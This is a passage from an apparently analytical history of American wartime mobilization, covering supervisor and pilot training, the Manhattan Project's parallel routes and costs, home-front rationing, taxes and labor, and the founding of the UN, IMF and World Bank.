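Within a year, firms that had taken one course sold 5.3 percent more than firms that had taken none. The sales gap peaked at 21.7 percent in the eighth year, while the productivity gap grew from 6 percent to 27 percent by the tenth. Firms improved mainly in the area they had studied. For example, those that took Job Relations had fewer strikes, and those that took Job Instruction spent less on repairs and injuries. Ninety percent of all trained firms survived for ten years, compared with 64 percent of untrained firms. Suppliers and customers of trained firms also became more productive.

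A productivity gain of a quarter is large for ten hours of class per supervisor, though Bianchi and Giorcelli point out that similar studies found effects at least as large. Lima, Moeller and colleagues (2023) reanalyzed the same data and got similar results, so the calculations appear sound. The data need more checking. According to the working paper, the applicants employed 12 million manufacturing workers in 1939, or 40 percent of the national total. But *The Labor Force*, a wartime article, forecast 16.5 million manufacturing workers for December 1942 and described this as more than double the number at the 1940 census. All American manufacturers therefore had at most about 8 million workers in 1940, so the applicants cannot have had 12 million the year before. The error may affect only the description of the sample, but the size of the effects remains uncertain until someone explains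 it.

Even if the estimates are right, most of the measured benefit came in peacetime, and TWI can explain little of the early surge in production. Only 8 percent of the trained firms received a course before 1943, and munitions output peaked that November.

### Teaching people to fly

A bomber crew can divide up navigation, bombing and gunnery, but it still needs a trained pilot. Before the war the Army's flying course took a year. The Army cut it to nine months in 1939, to seven in 1940, and to 27 weeks soon after Pearl Harbor. Students in the 27-week course spent nine weeks each in primary, basic and advanced schools and flew about 200 hours in all. Before going to war, they trained for several more months in the fighters or bombers they would fly.

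The Army raised its target from 7,000 pilots a year in mid-1940 to 30,000 by the end of that year, and to about 100,000 in late 1942. Between January 1941 and August 1945, about 192,000 cadets graduated as pilots. Another 133,000, about 41 percent of those who started, failed or died in training.

To find enough pilot candidates, the Army stopped requiring two years of college in early 1942 and relied on tests of knowledge, judgment and coordination. Psychologists combined the results into a score from 1 to 9. About 4 percent of students with the top score failed primary training, compared with about 77 percent of those with the bottom score. The tests let the Army recruit from a much larger group without wasting as many places on people likely to fail. In 1944, when the Army had more pilots than it needed, it raised the qualifying score and lengthened each stage of training to ten weeks.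 The earlier minimum length of training had evidently reflected how badly the Army needed pilots, as well as how long people took to learn.

Roughly 15,000 people died in Army flying accidents inside the United States between December 1941 and August 1945. The number of students killed was lower, because some of the dead were on transport or delivery flights and many had already earned their wings and were learning to handle combat aircraft. Military flying was dangerous even in peacetime, so haste was not the only cause. But accidents per hour flown fell by roughly a third between 1942 and 1944, which suggests that the early rush, with new instructors and unfamiliar aircraft, was especially dangerous.

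Germany went much further in cutting flying time because it was short of fuel and had to replace heavy losses quickly. Its new pilots had about 240 hours in 1942 and about 110 in the last year of the war, when new American pilots had about 360. Poorly trained pilots died sooner, which increased the demand for replacements and left even less time to train them. The United States could lengthen its training because it had fuel, instructors and airfields out of the enemy's reach.

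### Skills that still took years

When a trade is split into simple operations, someone else must do the difficult parts. Each narrow job at Lockland needed a fixture to hold the part, a machine set up correctly and a tested list of steps. Preparing these took toolmakers and experienced engineers, so dividing the work could increase demand for them while reducing demand for ordinary machinists. Much of what toolmakers and engineers know is tacit, meaning it is easier to show than to write down. TWI's own leaders advised plants to keep training a limited number of all-round mechanics through apprenticeships.

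Instructors were also scarce, because teaching took experts away from production and pupils could not teach until they had learned the job. TWI's chain of trainers grew quickly because each new trainer needed only a week of training. But if toolmakers take four years to train, the first class can't start teaching until four years have passed, and its pupils won't be ready until after eight.

Where the work could not be divided, training time fell much less than it did for lens grinding. The basic flying course shrank by about half and medical school by a quarter. Careful selection could help shorten training for some of these jobs. Early in the war the Navy had more than 200,000 people but only a few hundred radio technicians, just as radar was spreading through the fleet. A technician cannot learn to repair just one fault, because nobody knows which part will fail next. The Navy chose recruits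 with a hard examination and gave them most of a year of intensive classes and laboratory work. This produced capable technicians in far less time than a degree would have taken, but it required unusually able people, whom every other service also wanted.

Engineers gain judgment by seeing several projects through to completion, including some that go wrong, and an entrance examination cannot replace that experience. An emergency can also make long training harder to provide, because the same people are needed immediately. In December 1942 the Army began sending soldiers to universities to study engineering, medicine and foreign languages. It drastically cut the program fourteen months later, when it needed the soldiers as infantry.

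## The Manhattan Project, 1939 to 1945

The Manhattan Project had to make a weapon that existed only in theory, from materials that nobody had yet produced in useful amounts, while aircraft plants and shipyards made more of what engineers already knew how to build. The project's scientists tested the first atomic bomb on 16 July 1945. That was 34 months after Leslie Groves, an officer in the Army Corps of Engineers, took charge, and nearly six years after Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that such bombs might be possible.

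| Event | Date | Months since Einstein's letter | Months since Groves's appointment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Einstein signs his letter | August 1939 | 0 | |
| British report reaches Washington | July 1941 | 23 | |
| Groves takes charge | September 1942 | 37 | 0 |
| First chain reaction, in Chicago | December 1942 | 40 | 3 |
| First full-size reactor starts, at Hanford | September 1944 | 61 | 24 |
| Trinity test, in New Mexico | July 1945 | 71 | 34 |

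Counted from Einstein's warning, more than half of the time had passed before Groves arrived.

### The years before Groves

In December 1938, two chemists in Berlin found that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. Each split, or fission, releases energy and more neutrons, which can split other atoms in a chain reaction. Einstein wrote to President Roosevelt that this might lead to extremely powerful bombs and that Germany was probably working on them. Roosevelt did not hear the case for more than two months, but he then set up a committee within days. Its first spending, in February 1940, was $6,000 (Gosling, 2010, *The Manhattan Project*).

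Money was short partly because few physicists expected a bomb soon. Uranium-235, the form of uranium that splits most readily, makes up about one part in 140 of the natural metal, and nobody had separated enough of it to experiment with. In May 1941 a panel of the National Academy of Sciences told Vannevar Bush, who ran Roosevelt's wartime science agency, that a bomb was unlikely before 1945. The panel had not yet considered the fast chain reaction that a bomb needs.

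Two refugee physicists in Britain, Rudolf Peierls and Otto Frisch, worked out how much pure uranium-235 would explode. In July 1941 a British committee reported that about ten kilograms would be enough for a bomb, which could be ready in two years. The two-year estimate was far too optimistic, but the report gave Vannevar Bush a definite weapon to propose, and in October Roosevelt told him to pursue the research as fast as possible.

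The Americans were held back until 1941 mostly by a gap in knowledge, which two theorists closed with calculations rather than expensive equipment. An earlier start would probably have saved many months, but perhaps not the full two years, because chemists at Berkeley didn't identify plutonium, the other material for a bomb, until February 1941.

Even after Pearl Harbor, the work lacked a strong manager. The first officer in charge, Colonel James Marshall, delayed buying a Tennessee site that the scientists wanted immediately, and he could not get a high enough priority for scarce materials. Groves replaced him on 17 September 1942 and settled both matters within two days.

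### Several routes at once

Uranium-235 is chemically identical to ordinary uranium and only about 1 percent lighter, so engineers had to sort atoms by weight. They could pump uranium gas through barriers full of microscopic holes, which lighter atoms pass slightly more often (gaseous diffusion). They could bend a beam of atoms with a magnet, which turns the lighter ones more sharply (electromagnetic separation). Or they could spin the gas in a centrifuge. Plutonium avoided this problem because a reactor makes it out of ordinary uranium and chemists can then extract it.

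In May 1942 Bush's advisers could not tell which of these four methods would finish first, and recommended pursuing all of them. James Conant, Bush's deputy, thought the finishing times might differ by six months or a year for reasons nobody could foresee. Anyone who dropped a method now, he wrote, "may be betting on the slower horse unconsciously". *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty* (Lenfle, 2011) quotes the letter.

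Suppose that three routes each have an independent 40 percent chance of working, and that trying one takes two years and costs $500 million. Trying all three at once costs $1.5 billion and gives a 1 − 0.6³, or about 78 percent, chance that at least one works within two years. Trying them one after another gives the same 78 percent chance eventually, but only 40 percent within two years, and it may take six. This is cheaper because each later trial happens only if the earlier ones fail, so the average cost is $500 million × (1 + 0.6 + 0.36), or $980 million. The parallel program therefore costs $520 million more on average and nearly doubles the chance of meeting a two-year deadline. It also has a 35 percent chance of producing more working plants than needed. A fourth route would add less than nine percentage points for another $500 million.

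Nelson's RAND Corporation study *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* (1959) recommended parallel development when the technical advance is large, nobody knows which approach is best, and prototypes are cheap compared with the whole system. The Manhattan Project met only the first two conditions, because it tested rival approaches by building full-size factories. Only the fear of a German bomb made that much duplication look sensible.

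Routes that fell short on their own could also work in combination, which the example leaves out because it treats each route as a complete success or a complete failure. By mid-1944 none of the uranium plants was enriching uranium well enough by itself. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, then suggested using thermal diffusion to enrich uranium slightly before it went into the other plants. This method sorts atoms between a hot pipe and a cold one. Groves had a thermal diffusion plant built for less than 1 percent of the project's cost. By the spring of 1945 uranium was passing from thermal diffusion to gaseous diffusion and then to the electromagnetic plant, and the combination worked.

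### Building before the research was finished

In October 1942 Groves asked the Chicago scientists how far off their estimate of the material needed for each bomb might be. He expected them to say 25 or 50 percent, but they said a factor of ten, which he compared to telling a caterer to prepare for anywhere between ten and a thousand guests.

At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, Groves had contractors break ground for the electromagnetic plant in February 1943, a month before engineers settled its design and without first building a pilot plant. When operators started the first big ring of magnets that autumn, tanks leaked, welds failed, and rust and sediment in the cooling oil shorted out the coils, which Groves had to send back to the manufacturer. The first four rings did not run together until April 1944, four months late. A pilot plant would have exposed some of these faults, but building and running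 one might well have taken longer than four months.

Gaseous diffusion was riskier. Work on its half-mile-long main building began in September 1943, before anyone could make a usable barrier. By mid-1944 even the British, who had championed the method, had given up on it. Engineers did find a barrier in time, but without it the most expensive plant in the project would have stood empty.

The plutonium program kept a pilot stage but ran it alongside the main construction. DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium works at Hanford in Washington State, also built a small reactor and extraction plant at Oak Ridge. Tests there showed that one of the planned chemical steps would not work, and there was still time to replace it at Hanford.

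### First claim on materials, and one man to decide

Groves could use the top priority rating, AAA, which outranked the A and AA ratings that other war contractors fought over. When the electromagnetic plant needed more copper than he could get, the Treasury lent almost 15,000 tons of silver to wind the magnets. The government took land by compulsory purchase, and some residents had only thirty days to leave, according to the National Park Service's *What is the Manhattan Project?*

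This kind of priority speeds up one project by delaying others. It worked because the Manhattan Project was small compared with the rest of war production. The A-1 rating had become useless because too many orders had it.

Groves also forced decisions. In October 1942 he gave the Chicago laboratory a week to settle on a reactor design, telling the scientists that even a wrong decision was better than none. They chose a helium-cooled design, which DuPont dropped four months later for a water-cooled one. Although the first choice was wrong, the deadline got engineers working on a real design, and they found its faults.

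Secrecy spared the project most of the usual arguments. In February 1944, congressional leaders effectively gave the War Department a blank check while knowing almost nothing about the project, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs*. But secrecy also caused delays. Roosevelt had kept the Navy out of the bomb program, and a Navy scientist, Philip Abelson, had been developing thermal diffusion separately for years. Groves was out of touch with that work until Oppenheimer wrote to him about it in April 1944.

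### The reactor that shut itself down

DuPont started building the first Hanford reactor in June 1943 and had it running fifteen months later, according to the American Society of Civil Engineers' *Hanford B Reactor*. The reactor was a huge block of graphite pierced by aluminum tubes, which held slugs of uranium cooled by river water. Early on 27 September 1944 it reached a higher power than any reactor before it. About three hours later the power began to fall, and by the following evening the reaction had stopped. The next morning it started again, climbed to the same level and faded again.

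Crawford Greenewalt of DuPont plotted the decline in the reactor's power and saw the pattern of radioactive decay, as he recalls in the Nuclear Museum's *The Control Room*. The physicist John Wheeler worked out the cause. Fission was producing radioactive iodine, which turned into xenon-135, a gas that absorbs neutrons extremely well. As xenon built up, too few neutrons remained to keep the chain reaction going. Once the reactor stopped, the xenon decayed within hours and the reaction could restart.

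More uranium would supply enough neutrons to overcome the xenon, and the reactor had room for it. The physicists' design had called for 1,500 tubes, but DuPont had built 2,004. That was barely enough, since the power held steady only with about 1,950 in use, according to Physics Today's *Notes on Hanford reactor start up*. The article attributes the spare tubes to normal practice in chemical engineering, which was to allow a third more capacity than the plan required. Dale Babcock of DuPont, in a recollection published by the Nuclear Museum, says that he and a colleague had warned that the reactor would very likely fall short of its design power. DuPont changed the design just as the shielding blocks, with their holes for the tubes, were ready to ship.

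Some of the physicists had complained that DuPont was too cautious. Yet while operators could repair most of Oak Ridge's faults afterwards, nobody could drill new holes through a reactor's shield once the reactor was radioactive. Without the spare tubes, DuPont would have had to build another reactor, and the first had taken fifteen months. Parallel routes protect only against failures they don't share, so the two other reactors being built at Hanford to the same design would have been little help.

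### The plutonium gun

Los Alamos had planned to set off its bombs with a gun that fired one piece of uranium or plutonium into another. Together the pieces would exceed the critical mass, the amount needed to sustain a chain reaction. The pieces have to meet quickly, because if stray neutrons start the reaction too early, the material blows itself apart with little effect.

In April 1944 the laboratory received its first plutonium from the pilot reactor at Oak Ridge. Earlier samples, from a particle accelerator, had been tiny. Atoms in the new material split spontaneously five times as often, because time in a reactor turns some of the plutonium into a heavier form, plutonium-240. Months of further measurement confirmed the result, and no practical gun was fast enough to use the material in a bomb. Oppenheimer stopped work on the plutonium gun in July. As Lenfle describes it, the project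 now had no bomb design for its plutonium, and uranium-235 was still too scarce for the design it did have.

A side project saved the plutonium bomb. Since 1943 a small group under Seth Neddermeyer had been studying implosion, which surrounds a ball of plutonium with explosives and squeezes it until it is dense enough to sustain a chain reaction. The pressure has to be almost perfectly even from every side, which nobody had ever achieved. Oppenheimer reorganized the laboratory within about two weeks and put most of it to work on the problem. He also made sure the laboratory could restart the gun program within a month in case the measurements proved wrong. The team fixed the design around the end of February 1945 and tested the bomb in July, a year after abandoning the gun design.

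More physicists might not have brought the Trinity test forward by much, because in the last months its date depended on plutonium production as well as bomb design. Hanford's first plutonium reached Los Alamos only in February 1945, and larger quantities began arriving only in May.

### What it cost

The project had spent about $1.9 billion by the end of 1945 and $2.2 billion by the end of 1946. The latter figure was about fifteen times an early estimate of $148 million. In *The price of the Manhattan Project*, Wellerstein (2013) breaks down the spending through 1945.

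| | Millions of dollars | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge (mainly uranium enrichment) | 1,188 | 63% |
| Hanford (plutonium) | 390 | 21% |
| Uranium, graphite and other materials | 103 | 5% |
| Los Alamos (bomb design) | 74 | 4% |
| Other research, heavy water and overhead | 134 | 7% |

Nearly three-quarters of the project's money went to building plants rather than running them. The workforce peaked at 125,310 in June 1944, but turnover was high, so far more people worked on the bomb over the course of the war. *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?* (Wellerstein, 2013) estimates the total at about half a million. At Hanford, about a fifth of the construction workers left in an average month.

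At its peak the project took about 0.4 percent of American GDP. *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?* (Berg and Ho, 2025) converts that share to about $122 billion a year in today's economy. The monthly accounts support the 0.4 percent figure, since spending in 1944 was $939 million and GDP was a little over $220 billion. This was a small share compared with the 40 percent of GDP that went to the military as a whole. Wellerstein cites records that put Oak Ridge's electricity use close to 0.9 percent of the national total, which fits the project's size much better than the often repeated figure of a seventh, which Gosling gives.

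### How far the case stretches

The Manhattan Project is strong evidence that a government can take a new weapon from laboratory research to use in under three years, and build an industry on the way. It is much weaker evidence of the fastest speed possible, even for the years when Groves had all the money he could use, because several of its worst delays involved things that somebody already knew or suspected. The chemist Glenn Seaborg had warned about plutonium-240, and Abelson was working on thermal diffusion long before Groves built a plant for it. Better use of that knowledge could have saved months.

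The project also had advantages that most urgent work lacks. Physicists understood the principle of a chain reaction before the project began, although they disagreed widely about the numbers. Only a handful of bombs were needed, so the weapon itself never had to be mass-produced. The project had one goal and one customer. The Congressional Research Service contrasts this with federal research on energy technology, which cost $118 billion between 1974 and 2008, against $22 billion for the bomb, both in 2008 dollars. The energy programs had to protect the environment, spread the risk among several sources of energy and produce things that private companies could sell. Groves had to persuade very few people, and nobody had to change their habits to use the bomb.

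The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. Its scientists knew that a bomb was possible, and Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, had passed them American secrets. The Soviet project had about 600,000 people, by an estimate Wellerstein reports, but still took longer than Groves had. The war had wrecked much of Soviet industry, which complicates the comparison, but it suggests that a large part of the time went on mining uranium and building plants, which stolen designs could shorten only a little. In June 1945, American industrialists had told officials to expect a lead of three to ten years.

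In November 2024, a commission advising Congress proposed a program like the Manhattan Project for artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at every mental task. In Hyperdimensional's *Questions, Unasked and Unanswered*, Dean Ball, who writes on AI policy, doubts the comparison. He thinks such AI may be less like a bomb than like electricity or the computer, which make many weapons possible but have many other uses, and he asks how sensible a Manhattan Project for electricity would sound. He allows that giant data centers, if AI needs them, might suit that kind of organization, as the plants at Oak Ridge did. But he asks who would choose among the AI companies' different technical approaches if the government merged them. Groves put off that kind of choice by paying for several routes at once, and a merged project would lose that protection unless it kept the rival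 approaches going.

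## Jobs, taxes and daily life on the American home front

Many war programs depended on households as well as factories, unlike the atomic bomb project, which Leslie Groves could run without changing how most Americans lived. Between 1941 and 1945 the federal government limited what people could buy and made most workers pay income tax for the first time. War plants drew millions of people into new towns and unfamiliar jobs. People adapted their behavior almost as fast as factories switched products, but their attitudes about who should have a job or live next door changed more slowly.

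### Ration books and price ceilings

Rationing started with tires in January 1942, as Japan was overrunning the rubber plantations of Southeast Asia. Sugar followed in May. Schoolteachers issued the first ration books to well over 100 million people in about four days, which was possible because nearly every neighborhood already had a school. By the spring of 1943 the Office of Price Administration (OPA), the agency in charge, was also rationing gasoline, shoes, coffee, canned food, meat, butter and cheese. The OPA rationed gasoline even where it was plentiful, because people who drove less wore out fewer tires.

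In March 1943 the OPA introduced a points system for food. Each person received stamps worth 48 points a month for canned and other processed food, and shoppers needed points as well as money to buy it. If canned peaches ran short, the OPA could raise the number of points they required until enough shoppers chose something else. Grocers needed the stamps to buy new stock from wholesalers, so a grocer who sold food without collecting them would soon be unable to restock. This meant the OPA didn't have to watch every sale. About 5,500 local boards, staffed largely by volunteers, decided who could have extra gasoline or a new tire.

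The OPA also controlled prices. In April 1942 it ordered most sellers to charge no more than their highest price in March. The order left out much of the food supply, and food prices kept rising until Congress and Roosevelt tightened the rules. The official consumer price index rose about 11 percent in 1942, but only about 2 percent a year in 1944 and 1945. Actual prices rose faster than the index because some manufacturers used poorer materials or dropped their cheaper lines, and the index missed illegal sales.

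Most black-market trade was in meat and gasoline. Small slaughterhouses sold meat outside the rationing system, butchers overcharged favored customers, and criminals stole or forged gasoline coupons. Nobody knows how large this trade was. Roughly a fifth of Americans told wartime pollsters that buying on the black market was sometimes justified.

Even so, most people wanted the controls. In October 1945, two months after Japan surrendered, 72 percent of Americans opposed removing all price ceilings, according to surveys compiled in *The Quarter's Polls* (Jackson, 1946). But the share who would vote to keep both wage and price controls had fallen from 77 percent in August to 67 percent.

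People also joined drives that added little to production. According to Smithsonian magazine's *The Biggest Industrial Boom in U.S. History*, a drive for silk and nylon stockings collected 880,000 pounds in four months, a tiny fraction of what parachute makers needed. The article adds that scrap drives had almost no effect on output, though historians credit them with promoting patriotism.

### An income tax for most earners

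The number of Americans who filed returns and owed income tax rose from about 4 million for 1939 to about 43 million for 1945. Congress repeatedly lowered the income at which the tax began, while rising wages lifted more people above it. A childless married couple with $2,000 a year after deductions owed nothing for 1939, $42 for 1941 and $140 for 1942.

That $140 was more than three weeks' income, and under the old system the couple would have paid it in 1943, after spending most of what they earned in 1942. Wealthier taxpayers could set money aside, but many wage earners had never had to. The Treasury wanted employers to withhold the tax from each paycheck, but in the first year people would then have to pay both the previous year's tax and the current year's.

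Beardsley Ruml, the treasurer of Macy's department store, proposed canceling a year's tax. Roosevelt objected that this would benefit the rich most. After months of political bargaining, which caused most of the delay in introducing tax withholding, Congress canceled three-quarters of one year's tax for most people and all of it for those who owed very little. Roosevelt signed the law on 9 June 1943, and withholding began on 1 July. Employers could start within three weeks because they had been deducting Social Security contributions from wages since 1937.

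Individual income tax receipts rose from about $1 billion in fiscal 1940 to nearly $20 billion in fiscal 1944. Withholding continued after the war, and people seem to have grown used to the tax. In November 1945 Congress was considering a plan to exempt many families and cut everyone else's bill by about a tenth. In the poll that Jackson reports, 52 percent thought these cuts were enough for now, and 31 percent wanted larger ones.

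### Crowded towns and new workers

About 15 million civilians moved to another county during the war, many of them to ports and factory towns. Employment at shipyards in Beaumont, Texas, rose from 2,800 in 1941 to 29,600 in 1943, according to government records cited in *The Rise and Fall of Female Labor Force Participation* (Rose 2018).

Builders could not keep up with the demand for housing, partly because the war industries had first claim on metal and lumber, and partly because few investors wanted to build permanent houses for a temporary boom. In some shipyard towns, workers on different shifts rented the same bed. Federal officials proposed a permanent new town near Ford's Willow Run bomber plant, but Ford and local politicians opposed it. Many workers lived in trailers or commuted from Detroit, and the government's first dormitories opened only in early 1943, months after the plant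 finished its first bomber.

At first, many defense employers refused to hire Black workers or offered them only menial jobs. In 1941 A. Philip Randolph, who led a union of Black railroad porters, threatened a mass march on Washington. Roosevelt responded on 25 June with an order banning discrimination in defense industries and the federal government, and Randolph called off the march. The order created a committee to investigate complaints, but the committee had few staff and could not fine anyone.

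Black workers' share of war production jobs rose from about 3 percent in early 1942 to about 8 percent by late 1944. Most of this rise came more than a year after the order, when employers were running short of white recruits, so the ban probably would have achieved little without the labor shortage. Half a million Black Americans moved north and west for jobs in aircraft and munitions factories, according to Smithsonian magazine.

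White residents and workers often resisted Black people's moves into new jobs and neighborhoods. In February 1942 a white crowd in Detroit stopped Black families from moving into a new federal housing project. In early June 1943 about 25,000 white workers walked out of the city's Packard engine plant because the company had promoted three Black workers. Later that month a fight at a crowded park grew into a riot that killed 34 people before federal troops restored order. Twenty-five of the dead were Black, and police had killed 17 of them. Within about two years employers had changed whom they hired, but Black newcomers still had to crowd into the few neighborhoods open to them.

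Pay became more equal in the 1940s. In 1940 a man at the 90th percentile of wages earned roughly four times as much as one at the 10th, and by 1950 he earned about three times as much. The economists Claudia Goldin and Robert Margo named this the Great Compression. War plants had bid up the pay of less skilled workers, and from October 1942 employers needed a federal board's approval for most raises, which the board gave most readily to the lowest paid. Black men's average earnings rose from a little over two-fifths of white men's in 1940 to over half in 1950. The overall wage gap stayed narrow for more than two decades, long after the board had closed, so wage controls alone cannot explain why it lasted.

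### Women in war work

The number of women working or looking for work rose by about 6.7 million between December 1940 and June 1945, or almost half. Rose gives a breakdown of women's jobs by industry, in millions:

| | 1940 | March 1944 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing | 2.5 | 5.6 | 3.8 |
| Wholesale and retail trade | 2.2 | 3.2 | 3.9 |
| Finance, business, repair and professional services | 2.6 | 2.7 | 3.8 |
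| Domestic, personal and recreation services | 3.2 | 2.7 | 3.0 |
| All industries | 11.9 | 16.5 | 16.7 |

The number of women in aircraft factories nearly tripled in the ten months to March 1943. Many of the women in war plants had held paid jobs before. A third of those in manufacturing in March 1944 had been working in other industries before Pearl Harbor. Married women made up 44 percent of all women workers that spring, but only about 8 percent of women workers had a husband away in the armed forces.

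Higher pay is only part of the explanation. *Shocking Labor Supply* (Goldin and Olivetti, 2013) cites estimates that women's average wages, after taxes and inflation, fell by 4 percent between 1940 and 1944. But the average may not show how much a woman gained by moving to a war plant. When an ordnance factory in St. Louis laid off women who had earned 85 to 90 cents an hour, many could find only jobs paying 45 to 50 cents. Unemployment had also been about 15 percent in 1940, so some women who wanted work could not have found it before the war. Other women took jobs because they wanted to help win the war.

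Rose compared 407 local areas to test whether women were mainly replacing drafted men. Women's employment in war-related industries grew much faster where the government placed more military contracts, but no faster where the Army took a larger share of the men. New factory jobs therefore seem to have contributed more to this growth than the vacancies left by drafted men.

Child care came too late to explain the increase. Ferrie and colleagues traced the federal program in *Mobilizing the Manpower of Mothers* (2024). Officials announced it in August 1942, but Congress and rival agencies argued for another year over its funding and control. Roosevelt approved a settlement in August 1943, three months before munitions output peaked. The centers were good but expensive, costing about $627 a year for each preschool child, or roughly a quarter of a typical family's income. At the peak in July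 1944, 130,000 children were enrolled in 3,102 centers, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Child Care*. Even cities with centers had room for only about 2 percent of children aged two to eleven.

Officials had been reluctant to recruit mothers. The War Manpower Commission asked employers to hire women with young children only after other sources of labor had run out. Ferrie and colleagues looked at thousands of recruiting posters and found none that showed a woman with a young child. The child care centers also went mainly to cities where more mothers had already been working before the war. Most mothers who took war jobs had to rely on relatives, neighbors or older children, as they would have in peacetime.

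### Leaving the factories

The war industries shrank even faster than they had grown. Ordnance plants employed 1.36 million people in March 1945 and 250,000 by September. Many returning soldiers had a legal right to their old jobs, and employers often gave other veterans priority too.

Most women seem to have wanted to stay, though some were glad to leave. SSRIC, a teaching center for social science data, cites wartime government surveys in which three-quarters of working women hoped to keep working after the war. The records Rose examined suggest that many tried. In October 1945 women made up 60 percent of people claiming unemployment benefits in Atlanta, 69 percent in Trenton and 77 percent in Columbus, although they had been only about 35 percent of the labor force. Claimants had to be looking for work and could not have quit voluntarily. Between 60 and 81 percent of the openings at public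 employment offices in those cities were for men only, and the jobs open to women paid about half what the claimants had earned before.

Economists disagree about how much of the wartime change lasted. Goldin (1991), in *The Role of World War II in the Rise of Women's Employment*, used surveys from 1944 and 1951 that asked women about their past jobs. Most of the women who started work during the war had stopped by 1950. Half of the married women working in 1950 were already working in 1940, and more than half of the decade's new entrants started after the war. The war therefore directly caused only a modest part of the growth in married women's employment during the 1940s.

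Acemoglu, Autor and Lyle (2004), in *Women, War, and Wages*, found a larger effect by comparing states. About 40 to 55 percent of men aged 18 to 44 served, depending on the state. Women worked about 1.1 more weeks in 1950 in states where that share was ten percentage points higher. This difference did not exist in 1940 and did not grow in the 1950s. The economists conclude that the war drew women into jobs that some of them kept. They also found that the extra women workers widened the pay gap between men with high-school and college educations, so women's entry cannot explain why men's pay became more equal overall.

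Rose objects that military service is a poor measure of women's war work, since the two were barely related. The census also changed how it counted weeks, so a woman who worked two days a week all year would have reported about 21 full-time weeks in 1940 but 52 weeks in 1950. On measures that did not change, women in states that sent more men to war worked longer hours in 1950 but were no more likely to be in the labor force. Rose then compared areas by the growth of women's war work. Where that growth was one standard deviation above average, women's labor force participation in 1950 was only about 0.3 percentage points higher than it would otherwise have been, a difference too small to distinguish from chance.

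This is the more direct test for factory work but weaker evidence on office work, because four-fifths of the jobs in Rose's main source were in manufacturing. Goldin and Olivetti found lasting effects almost entirely among white married women who had finished high school. Most wartime entrants with a high school education had taken office or sales jobs, which did not disappear when the munitions orders stopped. For those who were married without children during the war, living in a high-service state rather than a low-service one meant about 2.9 more weeks of work in 1950 and about 2.2 more in 1960. Younger women may have lost out. Jaworski (2014), in *You're in the Army Now*, found that girls of high-school age got less schooling where more men served, and had lower employment and earnings afterwards.

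The comparisons between places cannot detect a change that affected the whole country equally. Before the war, for example, many schools and firms refused to employ married women, and these bans largely disappeared in the 1940s. If the war hastened their end everywhere, it increased women's employment by more than these comparisons can show.

### What people thought of working wives

In 1936 only 18 percent of Americans approved of a married woman earning money if her husband could support her, according to Gallup. The encyclopedia article *Women in the Early to Mid-20th Century (1900-1960)* reports that in 1942, 60 percent said wives should work in war industries. But when pollsters asked about married women's work in general in 1945, approval was again 18 percent.

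Most Americans had evidently accepted wives' war work as an emergency measure, which helps explain why behavior could change so quickly. Good wages, government rules and the wish to win the war could change what people did without first changing their beliefs about family life. Accepting the work only as an emergency measure also made the change easier to reverse. In 1944 soldiers could discuss the pamphlet *Do You Want Your Wife to Work after the War?*, excerpted in the American Historical Association's *Wartime Wives*. One of the pamphlet's questions was whether married women should be allowed to work at all if there were not enough jobs for everyone.

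Americans' support for women in public office depended on the office. In Gallup polls from December 1945 that Jackson compiled, 56 percent said they would vote for a well-qualified woman for governor if their own party nominated her, but only 33 percent said the same for president. In 1969, when Gallup repeated its 1936 question about working wives, 55 percent approved.

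## Founding the United Nations, the IMF and the World Bank

Governments founded three lasting institutions around the end of the war. Unlike gasoline rationing, which Roosevelt could order, these institutions required each member government to agree to join, and many governments also needed a vote in their own legislature. The United Nations (UN) was to keep the peace, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) was to steady exchange rates and lend to countries short of foreign currency, and the World Bank was to make long-term loans for reconstruction and development.

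| | IMF | United Nations |
|---|---|---|
| First official plan | September 1941 | December 1943 |
| Main powers agree on a text | April 1944 | October 1944, except on voting |
| Founding conference | 1–22 July 1944 | 25 April–26 June 1945 |
| Agreement takes legal force | 27 December 1945 | 24 October 1945 |
| Work begins | March 1947 | January 1946 |

The Bretton Woods conference in New Hampshire, which founded the IMF, took up about 1 percent of the time between the first plan for the IMF and the start of its operations. The San Francisco conference took up about 8 percent of the equivalent period for the UN. The World Bank was also founded at Bretton Woods. Its articles took effect on the same day as the IMF's, according to the United Nations' *Origin and Evolution*, and it opened in 1946.

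The League of Nations, the UN's predecessor, had been founded more quickly. President Woodrow Wilson proposed it to the Paris peace conference in January 1919, and its covenant took effect a year later. But the US Senate refused to ratify the treaty, so the League began without the United States, which had done most to create it. The planners of the 1940s spent longer making sure that the strongest states would join.

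### The bargaining before Bretton Woods

John Maynard Keynes, the British economist, circulated his plan for an International Clearing Union in September 1941. If Britain bought $100 million more from the United States than it sold there, the union would add $100 million to Britain's overdraft and the same amount to the American credit balance. Countries with surpluses would automatically lend to countries with deficits. Both would pay interest on their balances, which would give them a reason to reduce their trade surpluses and deficits.

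Harry Dexter White, the US Treasury's chief economist, started a rival plan after Pearl Harbor. Members would pay gold and currency into a fund, and countries in difficulty could borrow only from it. This suited the Americans, who expected to do most of the lending and wanted to limit it. The fund ended up about a third as large as Keynes's plan had implied.

Pressnell (1997), in *What Went Wrong*, a history of the IMF's early years, finds that Britain and the United States settled most of their differences in about two years of talks. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Best Decision* holds that the two governments exchanged proposals for two years without agreeing. The joint statement their experts published in April 1944 supports Pressnell, since the Bretton Woods text differed little from it in spirit. Sixteen countries sent representatives to a drafting session in Atlantic City that June.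 More than 700 delegates attended the Bretton Woods conference and adopted what was essentially White's plan, according to the IMF's *The Messy Legacy of Harry Dexter White* (2024).

Britain could not easily refuse, because it depended on American supplies during the war and expected to need American money afterwards. In the 1942 agreement on wartime aid, it had already promised to work toward ending discrimination in trade. Boughton (2002), in *Why White, Not Keynes*, agrees that the IMF's design follows the American plan much more than the British one, though he does not think economic strength was the only reason.

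The small number of negotiators also helped. When a British team visited Washington in the autumn of 1943, the talks resembled a university seminar more than a formal conference, and many participants were academic economists who already agreed on removing trade and currency controls. Pressnell thinks these conditions had a drawback, because the war had suspended normal trade and the experts could design a new system without facing the pressures that would return with peace.

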